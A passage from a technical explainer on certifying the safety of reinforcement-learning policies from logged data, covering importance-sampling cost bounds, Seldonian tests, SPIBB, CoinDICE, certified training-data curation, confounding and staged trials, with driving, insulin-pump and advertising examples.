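Capping lowers the estimate of a constraint cost, which is the wrong direction when the analyst needs an upper bound. The analyst can instead bound the average of 1 − g from below, where g is the episode's cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If that average is at least 0.92, the average scaled cost is at most 0.08.

This reversal also protects against missing actions. Thomas and colleagues prove that importance sampling underestimates a nonnegative return if the old driver never took some of the target policy's actions. Underestimating 1 − g overstates the cost, so the policy is more likely to fail. If no recorded episode matches the target policy, the direct cost estimate is 0, but the reversed bound is at least 1, so the policy fails any limit below 1.

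The reversed bound has a larger variance, because safe episodes now contribute their weights too. Suppose the true cost is 0.08, the weights reach 100, their average square is 5, and they are unrelated to whether an episode was safe. The direct empirical Bernstein bound then needs about 65,000 test episodes to certify a limit of 0.1, and the reversed one needs about 142,000, before any gain from the cap. But over a long drive the largest possible weight is often enormous or unknown, which makes the direct bound useless.

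The second test used a simulator of advertising decisions, built from a large company's website data. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step episode and the new one 0.086. Showing an improvement with 95 per cent confidence took 2 million episodes. Collecting that many was feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but would hardly be feasible for a car.

### Approximate bounds and their failure rates

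Two approximate methods need less data. A t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. A bootstrap draws many samples with replacement from the observed episodes and uses the spread of their averages. Thomas and colleagues use 2,000 such samples and a correction for skewed data.

They measured the error rates of 95 per cent lower bounds on a distribution with a long upper tail, using 20 to 2,000 observations and 100,000 trials. The capped bound never failed. The t-test's error rate was below the allowed 5 per cent with small samples and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

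In the policy improvement experiments, an algorithm using the capped bound could find a safe improvement on Mountain Car with 900 episodes. Keeping the candidate close to the initial policy, with the degree of closeness chosen by cross-validation, reduced this to 400. The incremental algorithm with the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The tests allowed an error rate of 5 per cent, but the observed rate of wrongly accepted policies was zero in a grid world and in the advertising task, and below 0.6 per cent on Mountain Car.

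These rates are for lower bounds on a return, where a long upper tail makes the approximate methods conservative. For an upper bound on weighted costs, the same kind of tail can make the bound too low. Suppose 0.2 per cent of recorded episodes have a cost of 1 and a weight of 100, and the others have a cost of 0 and a weight of about 0.8. The true cost is 0.2, twice the limit. A test part of 1,000 episodes contains none of the costly ones 13.5 per cent of the time, nearly three times the stated error rate of 5 per cent. Every weighted cost is then 0, so both the t-test and the bootstrap give an upper bound of 0 and the policy passes. Reversing the cost fixes this example too. Each weighted value of 1 − g in such a sample is about 0.8, which gives a cost bound of 0.2.

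### Seldonian tests

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) extends this approach to a general framework for machine learning. The user of a "Seldonian" algorithm defines the undesirable behaviour and sets the largest acceptable probability of producing it. The algorithm returns a solution only if it can keep within that limit.

An example on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website by the framework's developers, predicts university grades from the entrance exam scores of 43,303 students. Three standard methods had average errors that differed by about 0.3 grade points between men and women. The Seldonian versions had to keep this difference within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. They did so and never returned "No Solution Found". The large dataset helps, and so does the lack of distribution shift, since a grade prediction doesn't change which students apply.

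An insulin pump is closer to the driving problem because its decisions affect later blood sugar. The user marks past blood sugar traces that fell dangerously low, and the algorithm changes the pump's dosing rule only if the data give enough confidence that such episodes won't become more frequent. The user has to recognise the harm but doesn't need to write a formula for it. The limit is the old dosing rule's rate of dangerously low blood sugar rather than a fixed τ.

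### Staying close to the old policy

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, also take the old policy π_b as the standard, for several objectives at once. They fit a model to the record and let the new policy depart from the old one only where the model is reliable. In every state x it must satisfy

Σₐ e(x, a) |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε,

where e(x, a) bounds the model's error for that state and action. The model must also predict, in every state, that the change makes no objective worse. In cost terms, with probability at least 1 − δ, every constraint cost then satisfies

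Gᵢ(π) ≤ Gᵢ(π_b) + ε v_max / (1 − γ),

where v_max is the largest possible total.

This method does not assume that the record covers every policy, an assumption that Satija and colleagues criticise in the 2019 guarantees. It requires finite sets of states and actions, and it allows only small changes to the policy unless the record is large. For example, with γ = 0.9 and totals scaled to at most 1, limiting the possible increase to 0.01 requires ε = 0.001. If e is 0.1 for each of two actions, the policy can then shift only half a percentage point of probability from one to the other.

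Doing no worse than the old driver is not enough if the old driver broke the limit. For that case, Satija and colleagues outline a bound which, for costs, becomes

G(π) ≤ G(π_b) + Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π_b) + ξ,

where the hats mark the fitted model's estimates and ξ covers the model's error. Suppose the old driver averaged 0.13 over 5,000 episodes, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds at 0.149 with half of a 5 per cent error. If the model predicts a reduction of 0.06 and ξ is 0.01, the new cost is at most 0.099 and the policy passes. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm can return no solution.

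### Intervals without products of weights

On long drives, importance weights vary too much for any of these tests, so an analyst may want an interval around an FQE estimate instead. One way is to resample the test episodes with replacement, run FQE on each resampled record and take the 95th percentile of the results. *COptiDICE* rejects such bootstrapping during training because it takes too much computation, but it is manageable for one finished candidate. With 200 resampled records, two constraints and 50 passes per FQE run, it takes 20,000 regressions.

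The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the error of a model that can't represent the answer. In the two-state lane example, the model with a single number converged to 0.5 when the true cost was 1.41. With 5,000 independent test steps, its bootstrap upper bound would be about 0.55. The analyst therefore gets a usable interval for long drives by assuming that FQE's bias is negligible and the sample is large.

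Distribution-ratio intervals avoid refitting on hundreds of resampled records. CoinDICE (2020) raises the cost estimate much as *COptiDICE* does, by changing the probabilities of the recorded steps. It sets the size of the change, ε, to 3.84/N for a 95 per cent bound from N steps, where 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution, while *COptiDICE* leaves ε to the user. If all occupancy ratios are 1 and the bookkeeping equations are ignored, an estimate of 0.08 from 5,000 steps rises to about 0.091.

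CoinDICE's confidence level is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit. The 2020 work also includes an analysis for finite samples, and Polosky and colleagues adapt both the method and this analysis to their own learner. In simplified form, their guarantee is

P( cost ≤ u + κ ) ≥ 1 − 6 exp( c₁ + 2(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − 1) ln n − ξ/18 ).

Here u is the computed upper bound, ξ sets how far the probabilities may change, and κ is an extra margin that grows with ξ/n. The numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃ measure the flexibility of the function classes for the occupancy ratios, the multipliers on the bookkeeping equations, and the distance between policies.

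With n = 94,000 steps, as in the racing record, and all three dimensions equal to 10, 95 per cent confidence requires ξ of at least about 12,700, compared with 3.84 in the asymptotic version. For per-step costs up to 1, κ alone is then at least 0.25. So the finite-sample guarantee can't certify a limit of 0.1 at this sample size. The asymptotic interval might, assuming the sample is already large enough for the asymptotic result to apply.

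Polosky and colleagues don't describe a held-out test set, and their formula has no term for the number of policies the learner searches. Computing the bound on separate data would be safer. They measure the costs of the learned policies in experiments but don't count how often the true cost stayed below the bound, so the bound's failure rate is unknown.

### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming instead certify the share of unsafe episodes in a policy's training data. They assume that nobody has written a cost function. A person can only judge which of two short clips looks safer and, for a small sample of episodes, say whether each went over its budget.

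The method uses the comparisons to train a network V(s) that scores states. It models the probability that clip A is safer than clip B as a logistic function of the difference between the clips' summed scores. An episode's score is the average of V over its states. The method keeps the episodes that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

To set the threshold, the method draws 200 episodes at random from the record and labels each as safe (within budget) or unsafe (over budget). It then tests progressively larger selections, from the top 15 per cent of episodes by score to the top 70 per cent. For each selection, it computes the probability of seeing so few unsafe labels if more than a share α of the selection were unsafe. The selection passes if this probability is at most δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the method keeps the last selection that passed. If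 the smallest selection fails, the method issues no certificate and returns a conservative selection marked as uncertified.

With their settings, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15 per cent. At most 4 of those 30 may be unsafe, so certifying a share of 25 per cent takes an observed share of about 13 per cent. The guarantee is

P( the method issues a certificate and the unsafe share exceeds α ) ≤ δ.

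The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, because the scores and the series of selections are fixed before the random draw. Poor scores only make certificates rarer. Fixing a candidate policy before looking at the test data follows the same logic. The method could also cover several limits by labelling an episode unsafe if it breaks any of them.

Haroon and Fleming checked the guarantee on 14 tasks, with 2,000 new draws for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. The highest rate of false certificates was 7.8 per cent, within the allowed 10 per cent. The method issued a certificate on four of their 15 main tasks. Of the nine tasks they analysed most closely, it issued one on eight with α = 0.40 and on none with α = 0.05. The chance of getting a certificate can be predicted from the counts. On one navigation task, 200 labels give a certificate about 66 per cent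 of the time, and raising that to 90 per cent would take 360 labels.

Most certificates can be false even when few draws produce a false one. On the simulated Ant robot, fewer than 1 per cent of draws produced a certificate, and every one was false. Haroon and Fleming therefore report δ/P(certificate), an upper bound on the share of certificates that are false, alongside each result. For the navigation task, the bound is 0.1/0.66, or 15 per cent. Likewise, if nearly all candidate policies break the limit, a large share of those that pass a test may also break it.

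The certificate applies to the training set, not to the policy learned from it. The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, including tasks without a certificate. On a swimming robot, only 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained to imitate them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even when the training set contained no unsafe episodes, the policies exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. Small imitation errors can take the policy into states that do not appear in the safe episodes.

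The certificate on the data can still help other learners. The Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within budget in all 36 runs on certified selections from the four tasks. But all the labels came from the benchmarks' own cost functions, so the method has not yet been tested on human judgments.

To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming ran them in the simulator and applied an empirical Bernstein bound to their average costs. Ten of the 15 tasks passed with every random seed. The bound is a certificate in that it limits G(π), but it requires running the policy.

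Conformal methods bound the cost of a single future episode instead of the average. If a policy has driven 5,000 episodes and the next one comes from the same conditions, its cost exceeds the 250th highest so far with probability at most 5 per cent. If a different driver produced the recorded data, the analyst again needs weights to correct for the difference. Haroon and Fleming cite a 2022 method of this kind for problems with one decision per episode, and a 2026 conformal method for monitoring robots while they run.

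### What the bounds leave out

All these bounds assume that the log records everything that influenced both the old driver's actions and the outcome. Suppose a bend is icy on 20 per cent of days. The old driver could see the ice and slowed down on all of those days and no others, but the log doesn't record ice. In the log, the driver entered fast 80 per cent of the time and never left the road. A new driver who always enters fast would leave the road on every icy day, for an average cost of 0.2. If the analyst estimates the action probabilities from the log, each fast entry gets a weight of 1.25 and the estimated cost is 0. More data brings the upper bound closer to 0.

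It would help to have recorded the old driver's actual probabilities when the data was collected. The probability of a fast entry was 1 on dry days and 0 on icy days, so the fast entries would get a weight of 1. The weighted average of 1 − g would then be 0.8, and the reversed bound would correctly put the cost at 0.2 or more. Human drivers can't supply such probabilities, but a software controller that chooses at random can log them.

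The bounds also assume that road conditions stay the same as in the recorded data. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day for this reason. Even a small change can push a policy's cost above its bound. If a policy has a cost of 0.095 in the recorded conditions and 0.3 on snow, and snow now falls on one day in 20, its average cost rises to 0.105.

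A bound on G(π) limits only what g measures. An insulin pump could avoid low blood sugar by injecting too little insulin, which leaves blood sugar too high. A certificate for low blood sugar would not cover this, so high blood sugar needs a separate limit.

For these reasons, a certificate from old data usually leads to a trial before full release. In the advertising example, Thomas and colleagues computed a lower bound of 0.077 from 2 million old episodes, a gain too small to justify the effort of switching policies. With 3 million more episodes, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator for 1 million episodes and recomputed the bound with the new data included. Moving to a trial is harder in medicine. Stanford News (2019) reported that the developers of the insulin algorithm were not ready to test it on real people.

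A trial needs far fewer episodes because the new policy drives them and every weight is 1. If the cost is 1 for leaving the road and 0 otherwise, 29 supervised laps without a departure certify a limit of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. A limit of 0.01 takes 299 such laps, and one of 0.001 takes 2,995. If the operator plans three stages and wants 95 per cent confidence over all of them, each stage gets a third of the 5 per cent error probability, and the limit of 0.1 takes 39 laps instead of 29. The supervisor has to count every lap on which they took over to keep the car on the road as a departure, since otherwise the trial would measure the cost of the new policy and the supervisor together.
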